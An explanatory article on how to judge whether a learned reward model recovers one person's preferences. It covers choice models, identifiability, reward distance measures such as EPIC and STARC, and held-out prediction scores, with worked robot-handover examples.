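# Measuring whether a learned reward model recovers a person's preferences when the true reward is never observed

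## What a reward model of one person's preferences is

A reward model is a function that scores options, and it should give higher scores to the options a particular person prefers more. Engineers fit the function to answers the person has already given, such as which of two robot movements looked better, how four chatbot replies rank, or how many points out of ten a route deserves. A machine can then use the scores to choose among options the person has never seen. Companies train large language models with reward models that are usually fitted to many people's answers at once. Robotics researchers more often want one model per user. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), for example, fits a separate model for each person.

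A reward model of one person's preferences should match what that person prefers. Checking whether it does is much harder than stating this goal, because nobody can observe the preferences directly.

### Preferences, utility and reward

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". Someone can therefore prefer X to Y and dislike both. Utility represents preferences as numbers. On an ordinal scale only the order matters, so the scores 3, 2, 1 carry the same information as 100, 7, 6. A cardinal scale also captures the size of the gaps, so it can express that someone prefers X to Y twice as strongly as Y to Z. Even an ordinal scale requires that the person's preferences cover every pair of options and never form a cycle.

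The term "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal. Strictly, each step earns a reward, and the sum over a whole course of action is the "return", which corresponds to utility in utility theory. Researchers who study learning from preferences often ignore this distinction and speak of the reward of an entire movement or reply. The true reward is the unobserved function that they assume describes what the person prefers, and the reward model is their estimate of it.

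People disagree about what kind of thing the true reward might be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many economists take preferences to be only patterns in actual or possible choices. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, distinct from choices. A reward function that reproduced every choice the person would ever make would be entirely correct on the first view, but a mentalist could say that it still misdescribes the person.

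### Why learn a reward from answers

The alternative to learning a reward function is writing one by hand, and people do this badly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) studied reward functions that researchers had written for self-driving cars. For nine of them, they could compare the total score of a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with the score of staying parked. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher. By the team's rough estimate, even the most cautious of the nine would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American teenager.

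Specialists wrote these functions. In all eight cases where they described their method, they had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the car learned to drive the way they liked. A formula tuned this way can work on the simulator's roads and fail elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, concluded that a written reward is only an observation about what its designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

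Any of those designers would presumably have picked the parked car at once if shown the two drives. The main argument for learning a reward from answers is that people who cannot score behavior consistently can often say which of two behaviors is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) makes the same point about language models, where comparing two replies is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

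Answers come in several forms. In a pairwise choice the person picks one of two options, and in a ranking they put several in order. A rating is an absolute judgment, such as a score from 1 to 10 in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025). A demonstration requires more of the person, who has to imagine the behavior they want and then produce it, as *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. In a correction, the person improves on something the machine did. One can interpret nearly all of these as a noisy choice from a set. A demonstration, for instance, is a choice from everything the person could have done, though *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that this set may be infinite, which makes the interpretation awkward to use directly.

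No form of feedback is best at everything. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons between arbitrary pairs of behaviors rule out more candidate rewards than demonstrations or corrections do, because the latter only compare behaviors that begin in the same situation. But a comparison does not record how strongly the person prefers one behavior to the other. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example in which one kind of action is always worth 1 to the person. Another is worth 10, but the person notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise takes it to be worth 0. Comparisons will favor the first kind 60% of the time, although the person's estimates of the second average 4. Ratings could in principle capture the difference,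 but people find them more tiring to give and calibrate them poorly.

### A worked example: three handovers

Suppose a robot arm can hand a person a cup in three ways. Each handover has two features, speed and caution, and the person's true reward is a weighted sum of them. The feature weights, which set how much each feature counts, are both 1.

| Handover | Speed | Caution | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
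| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The set-up simplifies a real experiment from *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025), in which people ranked the movements of a robot arm that handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon. The paper also modeled each user's reward as a weighted sum, but its features were four numbers that a neural network extracted from each movement.

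To get from rewards to answers one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. Economists know it as the binary logit. Under this model the person chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B))).

Equal rewards give 50%. A beats B by half a point, so the person chooses A about 62% of the time. A over C comes out at 88% and B over C at 82%. The person's reward never changes in this story, yet 38% of the time they pick B over A. One way to picture it is that each option's reward gets a fresh random nudge whenever the person looks at it, and the person takes whichever total is higher. (How consistent real people are is an empirical question.)

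The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings. The person picks a favorite from the whole set, with probability proportional to exp(reward), then a favorite from what remains, and so on. For the three handovers, exp(reward) is 54.6, 33.1 and 7.4, which total 95.1. A is therefore ranked first 54.6/95.1 = 57% of the time, B then beats C 82% of the time, and the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.57 × 0.82, about 47%. Fewer than half of this person's rankings would match the order of their true reward. The next most likely ranking, B, A, C, has probability 31%.

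Both models can misdescribe a person's preferences, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the main weaknesses. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors. Plackett–Luce also requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. If the robot adds a handover practically identical to A, the model therefore predicts that B's share of first places will fall from 35% to 22%, even though the person has no new reason to pass B over.

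A common assumption is that people compare two stretches of behavior by adding up the rewards earned in each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes one car speeding toward a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher summed reward because only the second has touched anything, but most people would presumably favor the second. A rule based on how far each stretch departs from the best available decisions predicted real participants' choices better than summed reward did.

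### Fitting the reward

For any candidate weights, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each answer the person gave, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole set of answers. To fit the weights by maximum likelihood, one picks those that make this product as large as possible. In practice, one minimizes the average negative logarithm of the probabilities, called the cross-entropy loss. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression on the differences between the options' features.

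Say the person compares A with B a hundred times and picks A 62 times, then compares B with C a hundred times and picks B 82 times. The best fit reproduces these shares exactly. That requires a score gap of ln(62/38) = 0.490 between A and B, and of ln(82/18) = 1.516 between B and C. A has 2 more points of speed than B and 1.5 fewer of caution, while B has 2 more points of speed than C and 0.5 fewer of caution. So:

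2 × (speed weight) − 1.5 × (caution weight) = 0.490

2 × (speed weight) − 0.5 × (caution weight) = 1.516

The solution is 1.01 for speed and 1.03 for caution, very close to the true values. But few people would answer two hundred questions about three handovers. With ten answers per pair, split 6–4 and 8–2, the fit gives 0.94 and 0.98. If a single answer changes so that A beats B 7–3, the fit gives 0.83 and 0.54, nearly halving the apparent importance of caution.

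The method can fail when there is very little data. Fang and colleagues explain that if one option has won all its comparisons, its estimated score grows without limit, because a higher score always makes those wins more probable. The standard remedies are to penalize large scores or to use a prior belief about which scores are plausible. Dennler and colleagues use the second remedy, keeping a probability distribution over the weights and updating it after each ranking. Neither remedy determines the score's zero point, because the choice model uses only differences between rewards. Different rewards can also fit the same choices in more troublesome ways.

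### Three aims that come apart

A claim that a reward model has "recovered" a person's preferences may mean one of three different things. The model may predict the person's next choice, put all the options in the right order, or have found the feature weights behind that order. The table below compares the true weights with two wrong guesses. Weight alignment is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The middle columns assume that the three pairs come up equally often.

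| Weights (speed, caution) | Order | Choices predicted correctly | Average loss (lower is better) | Weight alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the truth | A, B, C | 77% | 0.50 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | A, B, C | 77% | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| (0.7, 1) | B, A, C | 69% | 0.56 | 0.98 |

A model with weights (1, 0) leaves out caution. It still ranks the handovers correctly and predicts the more likely winner in every pair, so a test that only counts correct predictions can't distinguish it from a model with the true weights. But it misjudges a fourth handover that the robot learns, with speed 3 and caution 2. The true reward for this handover is 5, the highest of all, but the speed-only model scores it at 3, below A.

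The weights (0.7, 1) are almost right, and they give probabilities closer to the person's real behavior than the speed-only model does, but they rate B highest. A robot acting on this model would always perform B, which gives half a point less true reward than the best option. The true reward lost by taking the option that the learned reward rates best is called regret.

Of these targets, maximum likelihood aims directly only at the choice probabilities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model brings its choice probabilities as close as possible to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. With unlimited data, the fitted probabilities are correct for those pairs if the person chooses as the model assumes, and otherwise are the closest the model can express. The fit may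 also recover the correct order and weights, but that requires further assumptions.

The philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that "reasons do not come with previously assigned weights." In his view, a person settles how much speed matters against caution while deciding. If he is right, a set of weights can still usefully summarize someone's choices, but the person may not have had fixed weights beforehand for the model to find.

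### The missing answer key

Every figure in the last table depends on knowing that the true weights are (1, 1). Nobody knows the true weights for a real person. Casper and colleagues pointed out early on that researchers mostly use reward modeling when they do not know the true reward, which makes direct evaluation impossible. The usual workaround is to train a system on the learned reward and have people judge its behavior. Their judgments reflect the quality of the training as well as that of the reward model, and they rely on human approval, the same signal that produced the model.

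Casper and colleagues class the difficulty of evaluating reward models as tractable rather than fundamental. That seems fair for the expense and the noise, which better methods can reduce. It is harder to accept for the lack of a true reward to compare the model against, since spending more gets more answers from the person but not the true reward itself.

The change is easy to see in studies that move from simulation to real people. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) measured regret in its simulated experiments. When 14 robotics experts then designed rewards for the driving they themselves preferred, there was no true reward to compute regret from, so the study counted violations of seven criteria instead, such as collisions and driving off the track. Dennler and colleagues gave their simulated users known weights and reported alignment and regret. For their 14 human participants, they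 switched to questionnaires about how much the robot seemed to adapt and how easy it was to teach, and asked which teaching method people liked best. These are reasonable things to measure, but a participant could give a robot top marks on all of them even if it had learned the wrong weights.

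## Different rewards that fit the same choices, and how distance between rewards is measured

Choices provide more information about a person's weights than a questionnaire does, but even unlimited choices may not determine them, because different reward functions can predict exactly the same behavior. Theorists call a reward identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Choices almost never identify a reward in this sense, although the remaining ambiguity is often harmless.

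### Ambiguity that does no harm

Adding the same number to every reward changes neither the person's choices nor the robot's. Choices also can't reveal the scale of the rewards if nobody knows how noisily the person chooses. A more general form of the model multiplies the gap between two rewards by a positive number β, which is large for a consistent chooser and small for an erratic one. Only the product of β and the weights affects the probabilities, so weights of (1, 1) with β = 1 and weights of (2, 2) with β = 0.5 both give A a 62% chance against B. Someone who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly can therefore show the same pattern of choices as someone who cares half as much and chooses carefully. The robot would serve both equally well, and the difference would matter only if it had to trade one person's wishes off against another's.

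Rewards that add up step by step allow another harmless change, potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns any number Φ(s), called the potential, to each situation s, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount that shrinks later rewards. For example, a robot might earn 10 for delivering a cup and nothing before that. Without discounting, a potential of 4 at the halfway point and 0 everywhere else means the robot earns 4 for getting halfway and 6 for delivering, which still totals 10. If it turns back it loses the 4, so it can't collect points by going back and forth, and every complete delivery earns the same total under both reward functions.

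### A fourth handover

Suppose a person always picks the handover with the higher true reward. Their answers about A, B and C reveal only the order of the three. If neither weight is negative, the order A, B, C fits any weights where the speed weight is more than 0.75 times the caution weight. The true weights (1, 1) and the speed-only weights (1, 0) both meet this condition.

This time the robot's fourth handover is a very gentle one, D, with speed 1 and caution 4. Its true reward is 5, the best of the four. The speed-only model gives it 1 point, which puts it third, behind A with 4 and B with 2. The robot therefore keeps performing A, with a regret of 1. Further questions about A, B and C could never have revealed this error. A single question comparing D with A would have, because the person's choice of D implies that speed can count at most 1.33 times as much as caution, which rules out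 the speed-only weights.

A person who chooses inconsistently can reveal more about their preferences than one who chooses consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the true weights predict that A beats B 62% of the time, and the speed-only weights predict 88%, so asking the same question a few dozen times would distinguish them. The questions still have to vary, because weights of (0.25, 0) also predict 62% for A against B, and a researcher who only asked about that pair could never rule them out.

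### Which data identify which rewards

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards would produce identical data, for many types of data. The data suffice for a given purpose if all rewards that would produce the same data would also serve that purpose equally well. The results assume unlimited data and, for noisy comparisons, Bradley–Terry choices with a known β.

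| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behavior | Only rewards for impossible moves |
| Noisy comparisons of complete behaviors | Potential shaping (with equal potential at every starting point) and rewards for moves that can never come up |
| Error-free comparisons of complete behaviors | All of that, the scale, and possibly more |
| Choices between lotteries over complete behaviors | Potential shaping as above, the scale, and rewards for moves that can never come up |
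| Demonstrations by a perfect expert, including every equally good action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Noisy comparisons narrow down the possible rewards more than error-free ones do, because the frequency of each answer depends on the size of the gap between the two options' rewards. Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form. Much of the extra information therefore comes from the assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the fitted gaps will still look precise.

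The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a new, unreliable movement turns out like A 60% of the time and like C otherwise. Its average true reward is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2, less than the 3.5 that B gives for certain. Under the speed-only weights, its average is 2.4 and B's reward is 2, so a robot using those weights would take the gamble, even though it ranks A, B and C correctly. Error-free comparisons are therefore not enough to find the best policy (the rule by which a machine chooses its actions) when chance affects outcomes.

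A learned reward can also fail in a new environment, because an expert's demonstrations depend on the rewards for an action's possible outcomes only through their average. Suppose handing over a cup succeeds 90% of the time, for a reward of 4, and ends in a spill 10% of the time, for a reward of −6. The average is 3, the same as under a reward function that gives 3 points whether or not the cup spills. If a wet handle raises the chance of a spill to 50%, the true average falls to −1 while the other stays at 3. Skalse and colleagues prove that the data place no limit on how wrong such averages can be wherever the environment's behavior has changed. Comparisons avoid this problem if the person sees and judges some spills.

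### Recovering a preference from finitely many choices

Economists have asked a similar question without assuming any formula for the noise. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019), an experimenter called Alice offers Bob a series of pairs of options to learn his preferences over all options, including those she never shows him.

Bob has to pick something even when he doesn't care, so total indifference fits any set of answers. To rule it out, Chambers and colleagues require preferences to be "locally strict": if x is at least as good as y, then some option very near x is strictly better than some option very near y. They also require the options in Alice's questions to eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and her questions to cover every pair of the options she uses.

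Their last condition is that Alice starts from a closed class of candidate preferences, meaning one that contains the limit of any sequence of its members. To see why she needs this, suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and Bob prefers larger numbers. Under a rival theory, Bob likes 0 exactly as much as 1, but his liking drops steeply to a low point at some tiny number and then rises. If Alice never asks about 0, she can always place the low point below every number she has asked about, so the rival theory fits all her data and she could still believe that 0 is one of Bob's favorites, however many questions she asks.

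Under these conditions, the preferences that fit all of Bob's answers converge on a single preference as the questions accumulate. If Bob sometimes makes mistakes, Alice can choose the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. Her choice converges on his true preference as long as she draws the questions at random, ties almost never come up, and Bob picks the better option more than half the time for every pair. She doesn't need to know his error rates, and this assumption about his mistakes is far weaker than the Bradley–Terry model's.

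Alice also recovers only an order, not the size of the gaps. The handover robot doesn't meet her conditions, because three options are far from covering all possible combinations of speed and caution. Answers about a full range of handovers would narrow the possible ratios of the two weights toward 1, the true value.

### Preference or mistake?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn about a person's reward without assuming that the person tends to choose what they prefer. They describe behavior as the product of two hidden things, a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behavior and can't tell which reward and planner produced it, just as you can't tell from the number 12 whether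 someone multiplied 3 by 4 or 2 by 6.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reward fits any behavior, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces that behavior whatever the reward is. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. Whatever the robot does, at least one candidate reward gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

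A scientist would normally respond by preferring the simplest explanation, and most of the paper argues that this fails too. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Any explanation must be about as long as a description of the behavior itself, since it has to reproduce that behavior. Three absurd explanations are barely longer:

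- The person wants nothing and simply acts this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and fails perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is much longer. It has to specify where and how far the person falls short of what they want, for instance how strongly an irrelevant number sways the price they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. Cultures and individuals also disagree about what counts as irrational, so behavior alone does not determine it. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this step as a conjecture with supporting arguments, and it is the weakest part of their case. They show that a sensible explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the behavior. If people do pursue goals imperfectly, the shortest program that produces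 their behavior may well include those goals.

That objection does not rule out an explanation in which both the reward and the planner are reversed, which leaves behavior unchanged. In the handover example, suppose the person has weights of (−1, −1) and tends to choose the option with the lower reward. They still pick A over B 62% of the time and A over C 88% of the time, and their choices also match for D and every other possible handover. A robot that maximized the reversed reward would always perform C, the worst of the four under the original reward. The two explanations are about equally simple, and either could be called the reversed one, because each is the reverse of the other.

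One could arguably invert almost any scientific theory in the same way, but this would do no harm if the theory were used only for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two theories of gravity that always agree in their predictions are interchangeable for that purpose. The choice between explanations matters for a robot because it has to act on the reward, and here the two explanations recommend opposite actions.

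The practical solution is to add an assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann recommend. They call such assumptions normative because no observation of behavior could establish them. The Bradley–Terry model is one example. The assumption about Bob is another, and although it is far weaker, it is enough to rule out the reversed weights.

It is still unclear how many assumptions are needed to separate preferences from biases. In the optimistic scenario of *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), a few labeled examples of biases would be enough for an algorithm to start making proper use of psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for that. For instance, the effect of an irrelevant number on a price is formally very close to a taste. Sammy Martin, commenting on the essay, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve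 of, since a bias often affects the two differently, but expects that some labels would still be necessary.

Nobody seriously doubts the sign of the weights for handing over cups, but the argument matters more when a regular pattern in someone's answers could be either a preference or a mistake. For example, a person who always prefers a slow handover right after a fast one may be showing an order effect, or may really want a rest. The correct reward depends on which explanation is true, but the person's answers are the same under both.

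### Measures that need the true reward

Suppose now that researchers do know the true reward, as they do when they simulate the person. They still have to decide what makes a learned reward close to it. With w for the true weights and v for the learned ones, the cosine that defines weight alignment is

alignment = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The formula doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, which is harmless, but it also doesn't depend on which options exist, and its value changes with the units of the features. For example, if speed is measured in units a tenth of the size, every speed becomes ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller. The alignment of the speed-only weights then drops from 0.71 to 0.10, even though nothing about the robot or the person has changed.

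Regret compares options instead of weights. Some researchers turn it into a ratio, relative reward, which divides the true reward of the chosen option by that of the best one. This ratio depends on the zero point, which choices don't reveal. B's reward is 88% of A's, but adding 10 points to every handover raises that to 96%. Adding a constant doesn't change regret itself, but regret describes only a single set of options. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) similarly notes that imperfectly aligned weights can still lead to the best solution, while relative reward holds only for the scenarios used to compute it.

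Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, wanted to compare whole reward functions without training a robot on them first. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), begins by removing any potential shaping. It replaces the reward R for moving from s to s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

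where E is an average over randomly drawn situations S and S′ and actions A. Two rewards that differ only by shaping become identical. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of moves, the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The result is 0 for rewards that agree up to shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites. A one-off choice such as a handover has no shaping to remove, so the result depends only on the correlation. The table shows the measures for the speed-only weights and for (0.7, 1), the nearly correct weights that put B ahead of A.

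| Measure | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.7, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight alignment | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Regret with A, B and C | 0 | 0.5 |
| Regret once D is available | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation distance over A, B and C | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Correlation distance over all four | 0.54 | 0.21 |

With three handovers, the speed-only weights win on both regret and distance. With four they lose on everything.

EPIC does come with a guarantee, which is that the regret of the learned reward's best policy is at most

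16 K ‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the true rewards, and K measures how much more often the best policies make any given move than that move appears in the coverage distribution. Because of the factor of 16, the bound is informative only at small distances. K can also be very large if the coverage distribution leaves out something important.

A distance between rewards can miss an important difference in situations that the measurement rarely covers. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a task where a simulated object must get around a wall to reach a goal. Their "Mirage" reward matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Measured over random movements, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, while a reward learned from comparisons was 0.069 away. Yet policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4,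 while those trained on the comparison-based reward scored −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Mirage's distance rose, to 0.40, only when the measurement combined random movements with an expert's.

Testing the policy that was learned alongside a reward can also be misleading. In the same experiment, the policy learned alongside one reward scored −5.4, but new policies trained on the finished reward scored −27.3. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call such cases relearning failures and urge researchers to evaluate a learned reward by training new policies on it from scratch.

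Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticize EPIC for comparing regret with the size of the rewards. What matters, they argue, is how much is lost out of what could be gained, which is the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC can also be above zero for two rewards that rank all policies identically. Their alternative, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), is a family of distances of the form

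distance = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂))).

The function c removes shaping and the differences that average out over chance outcomes, like those in the spill example. Dividing by the norm n removes the scale, and m measures how far apart the results are. A STARC distance of zero means the rewards rank all policies identically. More generally, the distance sets upper and lower limits on the worst-case regret, measured as a share of the possible gain.

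Gleave and colleagues noted that no distance can set a lower limit on regret in every environment, since in some environments actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem by comparing rewards within one environment at a time, so a small distance in one environment guarantees nothing in another. STARC in effect measures the angle between the two rewards after discarding everything that no policy in that environment could affect. Weight alignment also measures an angle, but without discarding anything first.

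In small random environments, a version of STARC had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The estimates are less accurate in larger tasks. With a simulated robot arm, the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. A reward with a second, false target had an estimated distance of 1.26, and the negative of the true reward had one of 1.71. The estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but a researcher who saw only the 0.90 could not have known that the shaped reward was equivalent to the true one.

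None of these measures can be computed for a real person, because the true reward is never observed. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) acknowledges this limitation for EPIC. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and trusting the larger clusters, but methods that share an assumption can all be wrong in the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) replaces the true reward with the person's own preferences between distributions of behavior, so the measurement again depends on asking the person.

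### Two equally aligned estimates that change places

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, tested the usual measures in robotics settings where the true reward was known. Their simplest example is a robot that drives at constant speed along curved paths. The user cares equally about short paths and smooth ones, so the true weights on length and smoothness are (0.5, 0.5). One estimate leans toward smoothness, with weights of (0.4, 0.6), and another leans equally far toward short paths, with (0.6, 0.4). The rewards are negative because they penalize length and jerkiness.

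| Weights (shortness, smoothness) | Alignment | Reward, task 1 | Regret, task 1 | Reward, task 2 | Regret, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the truth | 1 | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

Alignment does not distinguish between the estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). In the first task, (0.4, 0.6) has clearly lower regret. The second task changes only the location of the goal, but there (0.6, 0.4) has zero regret and (0.4, 0.6) does not. A researcher who ran only one of the tasks would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

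The reason is that small changes in the weights usually either leave the robot's path unchanged or change it abruptly. A robot may pass an obstacle on the same side over a wide range of weights, then switch sides at some threshold. The thresholds depend on the task.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove two worst-case results. If the alignment is even slightly below 1, the loss of true reward can be arbitrarily large. If the relative reward in a training task is even slightly below perfect, there are test tasks in which no relative reward above zero is guaranteed.

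The loss can grow without limit even when the weights stay fixed. For example, the true weights on speed and caution might be (1, 1) and the learned weights (0.7, 1). If one option has speed 10 and no caution, and another has caution 8 and no speed, their true rewards are 10 and 8, but their learned rewards are 7 and 8. The robot therefore picks the second option and loses 2. If all the features are multiplied by 100, it loses 200.

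This result is less worrying for most robots, because their features have natural limits. If both sets of weights have length 1, the regret is at most the distance between them times the distance between the two options' features. At an alignment of 0.98, the weights are 0.2 apart. High alignment therefore limits the regret when the options are similar, though the limit may be too loose to be of much use.

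To see how often the problem arises outside constructed cases, Wilde and Alonso-Mora ran three robot tasks: the curved-path robot with a third feature for closeness to people, a driving simulation with four features, and an arm that serves drinks, with eight features. They drew 100 random sets of weights and used each both as a user's true weights and as an estimate of other users' weights. Across 1,000 combinations of user and task variant, the average correlation between alignment and relative reward was 0.41 for the paths and 0.45 for both driving and serving drinks. Individual correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. For some users, almost any weights gave a nearly ideal result. For one user, weights with an alignment of about 0.95 could earn less than a quarter of the achievable reward on the study's rescaled measure.

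Reward in one variant of a task also did not reliably predict reward in another. The average correlation was 0.44 for the paths and 0.48 for driving. It was higher for the drinks, at 0.80, but even there it was sometimes negative.

These estimates were drawn at random, not produced by a learning method. When there are many features, unrelated weights drawn this way have an alignment of around 0.75 because all the weights are positive, so an alignment of 0.8 may be hardly better than guessing. The correlations also describe the whole spread of estimates, so they don't show how well alignment would distinguish between two good learners. Wilde and Alonso-Mora add that their tasks are simple and that they did not check how many published results the problem affects.

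Still, a single score can mislead even a researcher who knows the true weights. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest measuring reward on several test tasks, perhaps deliberately hard ones, which would have revealed both the reversal in their example and the speed-only model's failure on D. With a real person, the true weights are unknown, so a researcher has to either substitute something for them, such as the features of a favorite item, or check how well the model predicts answers not used to train it.

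## Predicting choices that were kept out of training

The most common check doesn't require knowing the true reward. Researchers set aside some of the person's answers, fit the reward model to the rest, and measure how well it predicts the ones they set aside. These held-out answers are real evidence about the person, but how much a good score proves depends on how the researchers score the predictions, which answers they hold out, and what they compare the result with.

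### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy is the share of held-out choices in which the model gives the chosen option the higher score. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half a success, so a model that scores every option the same gets 50%.

Log-likelihood also accounts for the model's confidence. It is the negative of the cross-entropy loss used in fitting, computed on the held-out answers.

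Calibration is how closely those probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives an option an 80% chance, the person picks it about 80% of the time. To compute the calibration error, researchers group predictions of similar confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of predictions that came true, and average the gaps.

Kendall's tau compares two orderings by taking the number of pairs they put in the same order, subtracting the number they put in opposite orders, and dividing by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties and every pair counts once, tau is twice the accuracy minus 1.

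The table applies these measures to the handovers A, B and C. The tau column uses the true order.

| Weights (speed, caution) | Accuracy | Average loss | Calibration error | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the truth | 77% | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| (5, 5) | 77% | 1.19 | 20 points | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 77% | 0.62 | 14 points | 1 |
| (0.7, 1) | 69% | 0.56 | 15 points | 0.33 |

The weights (5, 5) point in exactly the right direction, so a robot using them would always pick the right handover. But they imply near certainty about questions on which the person wavers, so their loss is higher than 0.69, the loss from always predicting 50%. A poor log-likelihood may therefore mean only that the scale is wrong, which is easy to correct. Good calibration proves little by itself, since a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated if the options appear in random order. In tests of reward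 models for chatbots, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, though the rankings by calibration and accuracy did not fully match.

Log-likelihood and calibration are suited to testing whether the model predicts the next choice, and Kendall's tau to testing whether it gets the order right. Accuracy is somewhat useful for both. None of these measures the weights directly, but log-likelihood comes closest, because if the questions are varied enough and the person chooses as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, only the true weights reach the lowest possible loss.

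With a real person, the only ordering to compare against is one the person gave. If this person ranked the three handovers afresh each time, the ordering from the true weights would have an average tau of only 0.55 with those rankings.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The main measure of this kind for robots and games is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. A trajectory is one complete stretch of behavior. TAC is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties and missing comparisons:

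TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgments.

The paper's example is a reward function for driving that gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above the parked car, whereas a person would presumably prefer the parked car. The two orderings agree on the other five pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. This score may seem good even though the reward function prefers crashing on every tenth trip to never driving.

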